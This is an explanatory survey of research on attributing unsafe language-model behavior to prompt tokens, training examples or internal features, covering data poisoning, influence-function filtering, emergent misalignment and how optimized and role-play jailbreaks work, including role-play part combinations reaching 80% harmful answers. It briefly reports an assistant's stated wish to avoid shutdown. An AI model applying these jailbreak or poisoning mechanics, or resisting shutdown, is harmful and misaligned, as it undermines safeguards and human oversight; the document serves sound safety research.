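# Does Unsafe Model Behavior Come From a Few Inputs or From Many Weak Signals?

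## What would it mean for unsafe behavior to come from a few inputs?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text it is given. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models still sometimes write things the developers tried to prevent. Two findings about where such behavior comes from seem at first to conflict. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden malfunction in models of four sizes with only 250 documents each, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. But when Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, deleted the training examples that a standard method had scored as most responsible for a trait, the effects were weak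 and inconsistent. Earlier studies had often found that such deletions worked little better than deleting examples at random.

Both findings can be true of the same model. To see how, we need to know where a model's behavior can come from, then distinguish the several things "a few inputs" might mean.

### How a model comes to act as it does

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples at this stage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, when the model makes mistakes. For a language model, a mistake is a poor prediction of the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The result is a base model, which writes fluently but does not yet act as an assistant.

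Fine-tuning comes next. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains further on example prompts and responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, and a reward signal makes good ones more likely and bad ones less likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole training recipe for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and "midtraining" used another 100 billion, chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. A shorter stage on long documents followed, then SFT, tuning on contrasting pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning of the kind used in fine-tuning, so a trait that appears only after fine-tuning may come partly from earlier training.

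After training, a model's weights stay fixed, while the prompt changes from one use to the next. The prompt is everything the model reads before it writes, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the conversation so far. When the model works as an agent, the prompt also includes the files, web pages and tool results it has opened. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. Researchers therefore tend to report rates, such as harmful answers in 60% of attempts.

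A model turns a prompt into an output by passing long lists of numbers, its internal activity, through many layers of simple processing units. Training creates patterns in this activity that represent recognizable things, such as a language or a landmark. Researchers call these patterns features.

The causes of unsafe behavior can be few or many at three levels: the tokens of the prompt, the examples in the training data, and the features inside the model. Having few causes at one level doesn't imply having few at another. A short phrase in a prompt may trigger a behavior that the model learned from thousands of training documents, and a behavior learned from a few planted documents may involve many features. The levels also differ in how hard they are to test, since checking the effect of a token takes only seconds to rerun the model without it, while properly checking the effect of a training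 example requires retraining the model without that example.

### Kinds of cause, and tests for them

Here, "input" means anything a researcher can remove or change, whether a prompt token, a longer passage of context or a training example. Inputs can cause a behavior in four ways.

A concentrated cause is a small, identifiable set of inputs whose removal stops the behavior. For example, a sentence in a web page that tells an agent to leak a password is a concentrated cause if the agent behaves properly without it. A diffuse cause consists of many inputs that each contribute a little, so removing a few changes the behavior only slightly. A redundant cause also consists of many inputs, but any small subset is enough to produce the behavior, so removing most of them changes nothing. A joint cause consists of inputs that produce the behavior only together. With the backdoors that Souly and colleagues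 planted during fine-tuning, the model gives a harmful answer when the prompt contains both a harmful question and the trigger phrase, but not when it contains only one of them. A joint cause with two inputs is also concentrated, because removing either one stops the behavior.

The same structures appear inside models. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the connections between a model's components as logic gates. AND gates require every incoming signal, like joint causes. For OR gates any one signal is enough, as with redundant causes, and ADDER gates sum their signals, like additive causes. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary.

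Three tests help to tell the structures apart. A removal test deletes inputs and reruns or retrains the model to see whether the behavior goes away. A keep-only test does the reverse and gives the model nothing but the chosen inputs. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, put both into formulas. Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its original answer on the full text x, and let r be the words that an explanation picks out. Then

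comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the picked words drove the answer, comprehensiveness should be high. If they are enough to produce it, sufficiency should be close to zero. On a fact-checking task, words ranked by LIME, a method that scores words by perturbing the text many times, had a sufficiency of 0.014 and a comprehensiveness of 0.212, averaged over several cut-offs. The top words alone almost reproduced the answer, but deleting them lowered the model's confidence by only about 21 percentage points. I read this as a sign of redundancy in the texts, though the benchmark was not designed to measure that.

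The swap test is precise because it replaces inputs with matched alternatives. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Blanking out part of the model's internal activity could spoil the answer for reasons unrelated to the landmark, because that activity also records that the sentence is in English and states a fact about a place. Copying in the activity from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest the same.

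The swap test can give very different results from the removal test when applied to training examples. Luo and colleagues studied four open models and a harmless trait, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples by estimated influence. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had unreliable effects on the trait, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the instructions but rewriting the responses strongly increased or decreased the trait, as intended, and had more effect than rewriting random examples in the same way. Rewriting examples can therefore be a good way to change a trait even when deleting them achieves little. The result does not show that the original responses caused the trait, because rewriting teaches the model something new.

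### Ten inputs and a 60% rate

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 60% of the time when ten particular inputs are present, and never when all ten are absent. Each of the following four arrangements would produce both results.

(a) One input is decisive. Removing it takes the rate to 0%, and removing the other nine leaves it at 60%.

(b) The ten inputs are additive and worth 6 percentage points each. Removing one gives 54%, removing five gives 30%.

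(c) Any two inputs suffice. Removing eight of the ten still leaves the rate at 60%. Removing a ninth brings it to 0%.

(d) Two particular inputs are both required and the other eight do nothing. Removing either of the two gives 0%.

The obvious way to assign responsibility is to remove each input in turn and record the drop. *Data Shapley* (2019), which proposed a method for valuing training data, calls this leave-one-out. In (a) and (b) the ten drops sum to 60 points, which is the full effect. In (d) they sum to 120, because removing either of the two required inputs eliminates the full effect. In (c) they sum to zero. The keep-only method also finds nothing in (c), because no single input produces the behavior on its own, so a researcher who ran both tests would conclude that none of the ten inputs matters.

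The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the gains of a cooperative game, avoids the problem with the sums. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the rise in the harmful rate at the moment it arrives. The Shapley value of an input is its average credit over all possible orders:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [ v(P with i) − v(P) ]

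where P is the set of inputs that arrived before i, and v is the harmful rate with only those inputs present. The values always sum to the full 60 points. In (d) the credit goes to whichever required input arrives later, so each gets 30.

In (b), the additive case, every input adds 6 points no matter when it arrives, so its value is 6. In (c), the redundant case, the first input to arrive adds nothing, the second raises the rate from 0% to 60%, and the remaining eight add nothing. Each input arrives second in a tenth of the possible orders, so its value is a tenth of 60, which is also 6.

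| | (a) one decisive | (b) ten additive | (c) any two suffice | (d) two required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of single-removal drops | 60 | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| Shapley values | 60 for one, 0 for nine | 6 each | 6 each | 30 for two, 0 for eight |
| Fewest inputs that alone give 60% | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Fewest removals that give 0% | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Filtering the inputs has very different effects in (b) and (c). A filter that catches eight of the ten inputs cuts the rate to 12% in (b), the additive case, but doesn't lower it in (c), the redundant case. A filter that catches nine leaves a rate of 6% in (b) and 0% in (c). But a filter can't be relied on to catch exactly nine. If it catches each input independently with 90% probability, the average rate is 6% in (b) but about 16% in (c), because two or more inputs get through about a quarter of the time.

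Data sources can have the same scores whether or not their contents overlap. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, give an example with three data owners. In one case, each owner holds a different third of the useful data. In another, the first two hold the same two thirds and the third holds the rest. Every owner gets a Shapley value of one third in both cases, but in the second case, buying from both of the first two owners adds nothing over buying from one. They also prove that, without some assumption about how the data combine, no rule that uses only the Shapley values can be guaranteed to beat random guessing at which of two subsets is more useful. The proof extends to leave-one-out scores.

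Wang and colleagues also show that Shapley values pick the best subset when a dataset mixes good and bad examples and swapping a bad one for a good one never hurts performance. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) likewise links good performance to effects that are close to additive. Experiments are needed to determine whether unsafe behavior in language models meets such conditions, which are likely to fail when examples are redundant.

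### What is enough and what is necessary

"Few or many" therefore combines two questions: how many inputs are enough to produce the behavior, and how many must be removed to stop it? The last two rows of the table show the two counts separately. In case (c), two inputs are enough to produce the full rate, but nine must be removed to stop the behavior. The pattern would be reversed if the behavior required all ten inputs together. Removing any one would then stop it, and by symmetry each input would again have a Shapley value of 6.

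Earlier work on explaining classifiers had already made this distinction. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) traces it to, among others, Dabkowski and Gal, who looked for the smallest region of an input that preserves a prediction and the smallest region whose deletion destroys it. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the features ranked highest by the usual importance scores were necessary or sufficient for a model's prediction. In models that predict income and credit outcomes, these features were often neither.

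They also offer a toy rule that shows how the kinds of cause can mix. A model outputs yes when 0.4 × A + 0.1 × B + 0.1 × C is at least 0.5, where each input counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. In the example, all three are present. Removing A flips the answer, so A is necessary. But A alone scores only 0.4, so B or C must also be present. Removing one input at a time would find A but miss B and C, because the answer stays yes when only one of them is removed.

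Real redundancy is often less complete than in these examples. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss backup components that take over when researchers disable the ones that normally do a job. In one study, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling the original component still had a measurable effect, but one that made the component look much less important than it was.

The planting experiment described at the start tested what is enough to produce a behavior, while the deletion experiment tested whether certain examples were necessary. A weak result from deletion has at least two possible explanations: the scores may have picked the wrong examples, or the remaining data may have been enough to produce the same behavior. The second problem can make even a planted behavior hard to remove, although its source is known. If an attacker plants 500 documents and a filter catches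 half of them, the other 250 may still produce the behavior.

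## How do researchers measure which inputs are responsible, and how can the measurement mislead?

We need to know what the scores measure to tell apart the two explanations for a weak deletion result. Researchers can test prompt tokens one by one, but testing each example in a fine-tuning set of 25,000 would take 25,000 retrainings, so they estimate each example's effect instead.

### Replacing one token at a time

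For prompt tokens, a common measure is the average causal effect (ACE), the difference in average outcome when a researcher sets something to one value rather than another:

ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

Here E means the average, y is the outcome, and "do" means that the researcher sets x instead of observing it. A word could be common in successful attacks only because attackers like to use it, so researchers change it to test whether it affects the outcome.

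In *SoK*, a survey and toolkit for causal analysis of model security, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) applied this measure to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. They replaced one token in successful jailbreaks with a meaningless padding token and let the model answer again. A judge model scored each answer 1 if it was harmful and 0 if it was not. The token's effect in one prompt is the absolute difference between the scores before and after the replacement, and its ACE is the average effect over all the successful jailbreaks that contain it.

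Suppose that a token appears in 20 successful jailbreaks. The original verdicts are all 1. With padding in place of the token, 14 become 0 and 6 stay at 1, so the ACE is 14/20 = 0.7. (The highest scores that Zhao and colleagues found were close to 0.7 for one automated attack and 0.15 for another.)

A token that scores 0.7 does not necessarily account for 70% of the harm. If the attack needs two tokens together, both can score 0.7, and neither score shows that the tokens depend on each other. If the attack contains two phrases and either is enough on its own, every token in both can score zero.

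Chance can also raise the scores. If the software picks tokens at random, a jailbreak that worked once may fail when the same prompt is run again, and that failure would raise the score of whichever token the researcher had replaced. The problem grows when researchers check whether replacing any single token changes the verdict, as Zhao and colleagues did in a separate test. If an unchanged prompt failed on 2% of reruns, then 50 replacements would produce at least one failure for 64% of prompts, even if no token mattered. Rerunning the unchanged prompt 50 times would show how much of the result is due to chance.

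### Estimating the effect of a training example

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. They come from 1970s statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended them to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

The derivation takes four steps. Let θ be the model's weights, and let L(z, θ) be its loss on example z, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts z. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over N examples. Now give one example, m, a little extra weight ε:

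θ(ε) = the weights that minimize (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(m, θ)

At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the list of slopes with one entry for each weight, we get

(1/N) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(m, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the weights move:

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(m, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, moving the weights would make the model much worse on the rest of the data, so one example can't move them far. Finally, let f be a measure of the behavior, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. By the chain rule,

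influence of m on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ)

The right-hand factor gives the direction in which m would change the weights, H⁻¹ adjusts for the rest of the data, and ∇f converts the change in weights into a change in behavior. Removing m corresponds to ε = −1/N.

Suppose a model with one weight is trained on 100 examples. If the average loss has curvature H = 2, the loss on example m has slope −0.4, and f has slope 3, then the influence of m on f is −3 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.6. Removing m should therefore change f by about −0.6/100 = −0.006.

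Nobody can compute H⁻¹ exactly for a real model. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 49 billion billion entries. Older methods approximate the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient step by step, often in thousands of steps that each take at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which leaves out interactions between layers. Within a layer, it starts by treating the incoming activity as independent of the gradients at the output, so two small tables can replace a huge one. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full table would have 256 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 16 million each and are easy to invert. The "eigenvalue correction" then uses data to re-estimate how strongly the loss curves along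 each direction defined by the small tables.

Even so, the method takes a lot of compute. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a report on tracing behaviors to fine-tuning data, Rosser and Lee needed about two hours on eight H200 chips to compute EK-FAC scores for their 25,000 examples.

### Cheaper scores

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, scored each training example z by the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

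score(z) ∝ cos( ∇ℓ(target), ∇ℓ(z) )

where ℓ is the loss and the target is a set of unsafe examples. The score is high when training on z would move the weights in the same direction as training on the target. Long answers cause trouble, because most tokens even in a harmful answer are harmless filler, and their gradients drown out those of the few unsafe ones. Pan and colleagues therefore used a small set of training examples that people had confirmed to be unsafe as the target, instead of the model's own long outputs.

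Other scores avoid gradients. Rosser and Lee tried three:

- An activation score compares the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The average shift on prompts that bring out the behavior gives a direction, and a training document scores high if its own shift points the same way.
- A probe is a simple classifier that reads internal activity. Rosser and Lee had a larger model write responses that strongly showed or strongly lacked the behavior, then trained the probe to tell them apart. A document's score is ŵ · (h(x) − μ), where h(x) is its average activity, μ is the average over all documents, and ŵ is the direction the probe learned.
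- A language model acting as judge reads each document and rates it from −5 to 5 for how much it might encourage the behavior.

A judge scores a document only by its text, so the score is the same whichever model trains on it. Probes and activation scores depend on the model, but they measure whether a document resembles the behavior in the model's activations, and a document can resemble a behavior without causing it.

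### Scoring against a concept instead of an output

Influence scores depend heavily on the choice of f. When f is the probability of one particular answer, the top-scoring examples may just share words with that answer. Grosse and colleagues looked for the pretraining text behind an assistant's refusal to be shut down, in which it said it wanted to "continue existing". In a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the answer but had little to do with its meaning; one was about Israeli coalition politics. In the model with 52 billion weights, the top passages were about survival and farewell, including a science-fiction scene with a computer that may be lonely. But even in large models, influence fell almost to zero when a training passage had the key phrases in reverse order.

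*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) measures influence on an internal concept instead of on a single output. For example, a probe or a similar tool might find a direction v in the model's activity that represents "evil". The method defines f = v · a(x), the strength of v in the model's activity a(x) at one layer, and puts the gradient of f into the influence formula. The score estimates how much a training example strengthens the concept, whatever words the model uses.

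They also showed that two faster scores roughly approximate this one. Ignoring H and a second matrix gives the "projection difference", v · (a(training response) − a(model's own response)), which is high when the training response contains more of the concept than the model would have produced. Leaving out the model's own response as well gives the "vector filter", v · a(training response). For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, ordinary influence functions 1,161, projection difference 142 and the vector filter 57. The first two times exclude preparing the Hessian.

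To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half benign and half bad: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong math solutions. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can cause broad harmful behavior, called emergent misalignment. They removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had a judge rate how "evil" its answers were. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The scores that take less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the math data. With insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1%, and training on only the most influential examples raised it to around 10%.

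The ranking of the methods changed on ordinary data. On OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations, full fine-tuning raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67. The vector filter is the crudest of the methods, but training on the 5% of examples it scored as safest produced the same ability with an evil score of 0.8. So the most faithful approximation of influence is not always the best filter. The four bad datasets also make the task easier than it would be in practice, because half of each is bad and a score can do well just by telling the two halves apart.

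### Testing features inside a model

Researchers can intervene directly on a model's internal activity, so estimates are less necessary here. In activation patching, the swap test from the Colosseum example, they copy activity from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. If the model refuses one request but answers a similar one, copying activity from the refused request into the answered one tests whether that activity is enough to cause a refusal. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the refusal depended on that activity.

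Single neurons are often poor units for such tests because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network that learns to represent the model's activity at any moment as a sum of a few features from a large set. Researchers label each feature based on the texts that activate it. They can then switch features off, strengthen them or use them as the concept in Concept Influence.

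Labeling a feature, or finding that it correlates with a behavior, doesn't show that it causes the behavior. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) started with 12,288 SAE features in a small Llama model and kept the 75 whose activity differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. A linear formula based on these 75 predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, hardly better than the 68.0% from always guessing the more common outcome. On a balanced set of harmful prompts it did better, with 63.9% accuracy against 50% for guessing. One feature was active on requests for conspiracy stories, but also on requests to extract the subject line from an email. By contrast, adding a single "refusal direction" to the model's activity induced refusals 94% of the time.

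The rules of a test can also make one kind of component look more important than another. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons most closely linked to safety, three models answered between 47% and 58% of the harmful requests they had previously refused. When they removed blocks of consecutive layers, the figure was over 91%, and they took the gap as a sign that the neurons back each other up. That may be right, but the two figures are not comparable, because they made only one intervention for neurons, whereas for layers they tried many blocks on each request and counted a success if any of them worked.

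### Checking a ranking by retraining

The easiest way to check a ranking of training examples is to hide known bad examples in clean data and count how many the method finds. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted harmful examples in the fine-tuning data of Llama-2-7B. In each method's top 100 examples, influence functions found about 6 harmful ones and LESS, a gradient-similarity method, found about 43. Their own score, which compares internal activity and the gradients of that activity, found more than 99. They argue that gradients over billions of weights spread the signal too thinly. But planted examples resemble the test prompts, so a method can find them by resemblance alone, and the test doesn't show whether removing the planted examples would change the model.

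To test whether the top-ranked examples are responsible for a behavior, researchers must remove them, retrain the model from the same starting point and measure the behavior. They also need a control in which they remove the same number of examples at random, because any removal leaves the model with less data and usually less training, which can change its behavior by itself.

Rosser and Lee's results show how much this matters. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign conversations, removed 6,000 examples by each method, and retrained:

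| Method | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation score | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Removing examples at random barely changed the proportion of bad ones, yet misalignment fell by nearly 5 percentage points. EK-FAC seems to reduce misalignment by 6.6 points when compared with no removal, but by only 1.8 points when compared with random removal, a difference that could easily be chance with 800 answers per model. EK-FAC also found more of the bad examples than the activation score did, but left the model with twice as much misalignment. The number of bad examples found was therefore a poor guide to how much removal would reduce misalignment.

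*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch, but in EK-FAC's favor. On a mixture of good and bad advice, a safety classifier separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC was less accurate, yet filtering with the classifier worked no better than filtering with EK-FAC. One possible reason EK-FAC did better here is the choice of f, which contrasted misaligned with aligned answers to the same questions. This contrast cancels out what all the answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice.

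Researchers also need to repeat the control, because retraining gives slightly different results each time. *MM-DataLoop* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, removed 9,967 examples that an automatic checker had flagged, and the average benchmark score rose by 0.49 points. Two of three random removals of the same size also raised the score, one of them to within 0.02 points of the result from the checker's removal. The score after the checker's removal was only 0.21 points above the mean for the three random removals, which is less than their standard deviation of 0.28. Paulo and colleagues retrained 12 times for each filter they tested, varying the initialization and the order of the data.

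Two filters that remove the same number of examples can still change the data in different ways. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning weakens safety, compares a gradient-based filter with a language-model judge, each removing 20% of the same dataset. The judge removed between 15% and 16% of each of three math collections, while the gradient filter removed 8% of one and 19% of another. A filter may therefore change the mix of subjects or the average length of the data as well as removing bad examples. Researchers could separate these effects by drawing the random control from each collection in the same proportions as the filter.

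### Why an informative score can fail as a filter

Influence functions describe small changes around a finished model. The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, but large models have many equally good solutions, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. Grosse and colleagues explain that the method instead approximates how the finished model would change if it had to fit one example slightly better while keeping its weights and other predictions close to their current values. They checked EK-FAC against this quantity, not against retraining from scratch, and expect the method to miss large reorganizations that occur during training.

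The approximation also predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the predictions for its members, so it can't account for redundancy. If any two of ten examples are enough to produce a behavior, slightly changing the weight of one may have no effect. All ten examples then score zero, and the approximation predicts that removing them together would have no effect, when it would actually eliminate the behavior.

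Grosse and colleagues found that a small share of the pretraining passages had much higher influence scores than the rest, but that the total influence was still spread over many passages. They conclude that typical outputs don't come from memorizing a few texts. This is good evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't show how many passages someone would have to remove to change the behavior.

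Even when a ranking picks out important examples, deleting them may have little effect. Luo and colleagues repeated the rewriting experiments described earlier, this time on refusals of harmful requests instead of a harmless trait. The original model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a standard safety test. Deleting the examples ranked as supporting refusal most lowered the score to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the responses in the top-ranked examples to encourage compliance lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. The ranking had identified places where new content would have an unusually large effect. Deletion may have done little because the remaining data taught refusal well enough.

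Results also depend on the size of the unit tested. If a dataset contains 100 copies of a document, deleting one copy may do nothing while deleting all 100 ends the behavior, so a study of single documents and a study of groups would reach opposite conclusions. The same can happen in a prompt when a sentence keeps its meaning after losing any one token. Smaller units sometimes work better. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) examines traits that pass from one model to another through data that does not visibly express them. For example, lists of numbers can transmit a liking for an animal. In its experiments, filtering out individual tokens worked much better than filtering out whole examples.

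## In a jailbreak prompt, do a few tokens do the work?

There are two broad kinds of jailbreak. In the first, a program searches for a short string that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The string usually looks like gibberish. In the second, a person or another language model reframes the request in ordinary, coherent language, for instance by giving the model a role to play.

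Removing a single token affects optimized strings and fluent prompts very differently. This difference doesn't directly show either that the jailbreak depends on a few tokens in optimized strings or that it depends on many tokens in fluent prompts.

### Replacing every token in turn

Zhao and colleagues took 500 successful jailbreaks of each kind. The optimized strings came from GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the standard search method, and the fluent prompts from AutoDAN, which also works automatically but produces readable text. The targets were three open models, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful. For each prompt, they checked whether replacing any single token stopped the jailbreak:

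| Jailbreaks that at least one replacement stopped | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized strings | 73% | 70% | 76% |
| Fluent prompts | 28% | 36% | 31% |

In Llama-2-7B, the highest average causal effects given earlier are close to 0.7 for optimized strings and 0.15 for fluent prompts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that optimized attacks depend on specific trigger tokens, while fluent ones depend on the meaning of the whole prompt.

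The contrast is probably real, because far fewer fluent prompts failed even though they tend to be longer, which makes a chance change of verdict more likely. But the exact figures are harder to interpret. Some of the highest-scoring tokens belonged to the chat template, the markers that software puts around a user's message to show whose turn it is, rather than to the added string. Replacing a marker might disrupt the answer to any prompt. And if the replaced token is a key word of the harmful request, the answer may become harmless because the request did.

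In Llama-2-7B, 28% of the fluent prompts had at least one token whose replacement stopped the attack, although no token had an average effect above 0.15. The decisive token must therefore have differed from prompt to prompt, which makes it hard to predict.

Optimized jailbreak strings seem to work through many tokens together, rather than through two or three trigger words surrounded by filler. Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, looked for tokens they could remove from such strings without making them less effective. On average, they could remove only 1.5% to 7.5% of the tokens, depending on the method and the length of the string. An optimized string breaks easily because it needs nearly all of its tokens. A token can therefore be necessary without being enough to cause the jailbreak on its own.

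### How an optimized string takes effect

The route by which the string influences the answer is more concentrated. Language models move information between tokens through attention, which at each layer adds a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens to a token's internal activity. The last tokens before the answer are template tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, so the information they receive strongly affects how the answer begins.

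Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested this route in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. When they blocked attention from the optimized string to the final template tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking the string's other routes only occasionally made an attack fail. The route seems to do more than get the model to open with a word of agreement. When they supplied an agreeable opening themselves and blocked the route again, more than 60% of the attacks still failed with most strings.

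They also ran the test in the other direction. They used 300 pairs, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request. For each pair, they took what attention had delivered to the template tokens in the successful run and copied it into the failed run. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. This route is therefore close to necessary for an attack to succeed, and it is often sufficient.

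To measure how far a string dominates it, they calculated each piece of text's share of what attention delivers to the last template token:

share(T) = ⟨contribution of T, total⟩ / ‖total‖²

The brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose that at one layer the string contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), and the string's share is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0)/16 = 0.75. Everything else has a share of 0.25, and the shares always sum to 1.

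Over the upper half of the layers, optimized strings had more than 1.5 times the share of other added texts, which included formatting requests and a handcrafted jailbreak. The harmful request contributed very little. Strings that worked on more requests tended to have larger shares (rank correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layer).

A jailbreak prompt needs many tokens, but they act through a small number of connections, and weakening those connections stopped most attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. On prompts chosen so that about 60% originally succeeded, success fell to 9% in Gemma-2-2B, 16% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two general benchmarks dropped by at most 2.2 percentage points.

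Part of the reason may be attention sinks, tokens that draw far more attention than others. Punctuation marks and the first token of a text are often sinks. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found that tokens in optimized strings tend to become sinks too. Weakening these sinks' influence cut attack success by up to 84%, and strengthening it raised success by up to 276%. These are maximums, so the usual effect may be much smaller. The sinks pushed the model's activity away from the direction associated with refusal, layer by layer.

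Attention is only part of the mechanism, at least in safety classifiers, which label text instead of answering it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, also from ICML 2026, reports that optimized strings first activate a small set of neurons in these classifiers' early layers, and attention then carries the signal to other tokens.

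### Are fluent prompts redundant or spread out?

The low scores for single tokens in fluent prompts could mean either that many tokens each contribute a little or that the prompt is redundant, so other tokens still produce the effect when one is removed. Removing larger pieces of the prompt, in every combination, can distinguish between these explanations.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, did this for role-play. They divided each prompt into a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions, and kept the harmful request itself unchanged. They tried all eight combinations with four different wordings and 457 requests on three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B:

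| Parts added to the request | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 19.3% |
| Instructions | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% |
| All three | 80.2% |

The complete prompt produced harmful answers 80.2% of the time, up from a baseline of 13.9%, and most of that increase came from its three parts working together. On their own, the parts added 3.8, 5.4 and 12.5 points, so if their effects were additive, the complete prompt would have produced harmful answers about 36% of the time. The parts were also not fully redundant, since none of them alone worked nearly as well as all three.

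No single part accounts for most of the effect, either. Applying the Shapley formula to these rates gives the persona about 15 of the 66 points, the scenario 24 and the instructions 27. Removing any one part from the complete prompt still leaves a rate between 51% and 66%. This is a weaker form of the earlier case in which any two inputs suffice. One part alone has little effect, two produce most of it, and the third adds a moderate amount.

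Single words within each part may well be redundant, but this is a guess, because Chowdhury and colleagues did not delete individual tokens. If it is right, the low scores that Zhao and colleagues found for fluent prompts have two causes, which the label "diffuse" would miss. The words within a passage can substitute for one another, and the passages work only in combination.

Fluent prompts also seem to take effect near the start of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and compared the model's internal activity on the two. They then surrounded both requests with role-play and measured how much of the difference remained, on a scale where 1 means it was as strong as before. When role-play overcame a refusal, activity in the later layers still distinguished the two requests at the requests' own tokens (0.75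 to 0.80), but much less at the final template tokens, just before the answer begins (0.09 to 0.14). When the model still refused, the difference at the template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Editing the activity there could restore refusal, so the weaker difference probably helps role-play overcome refusal.

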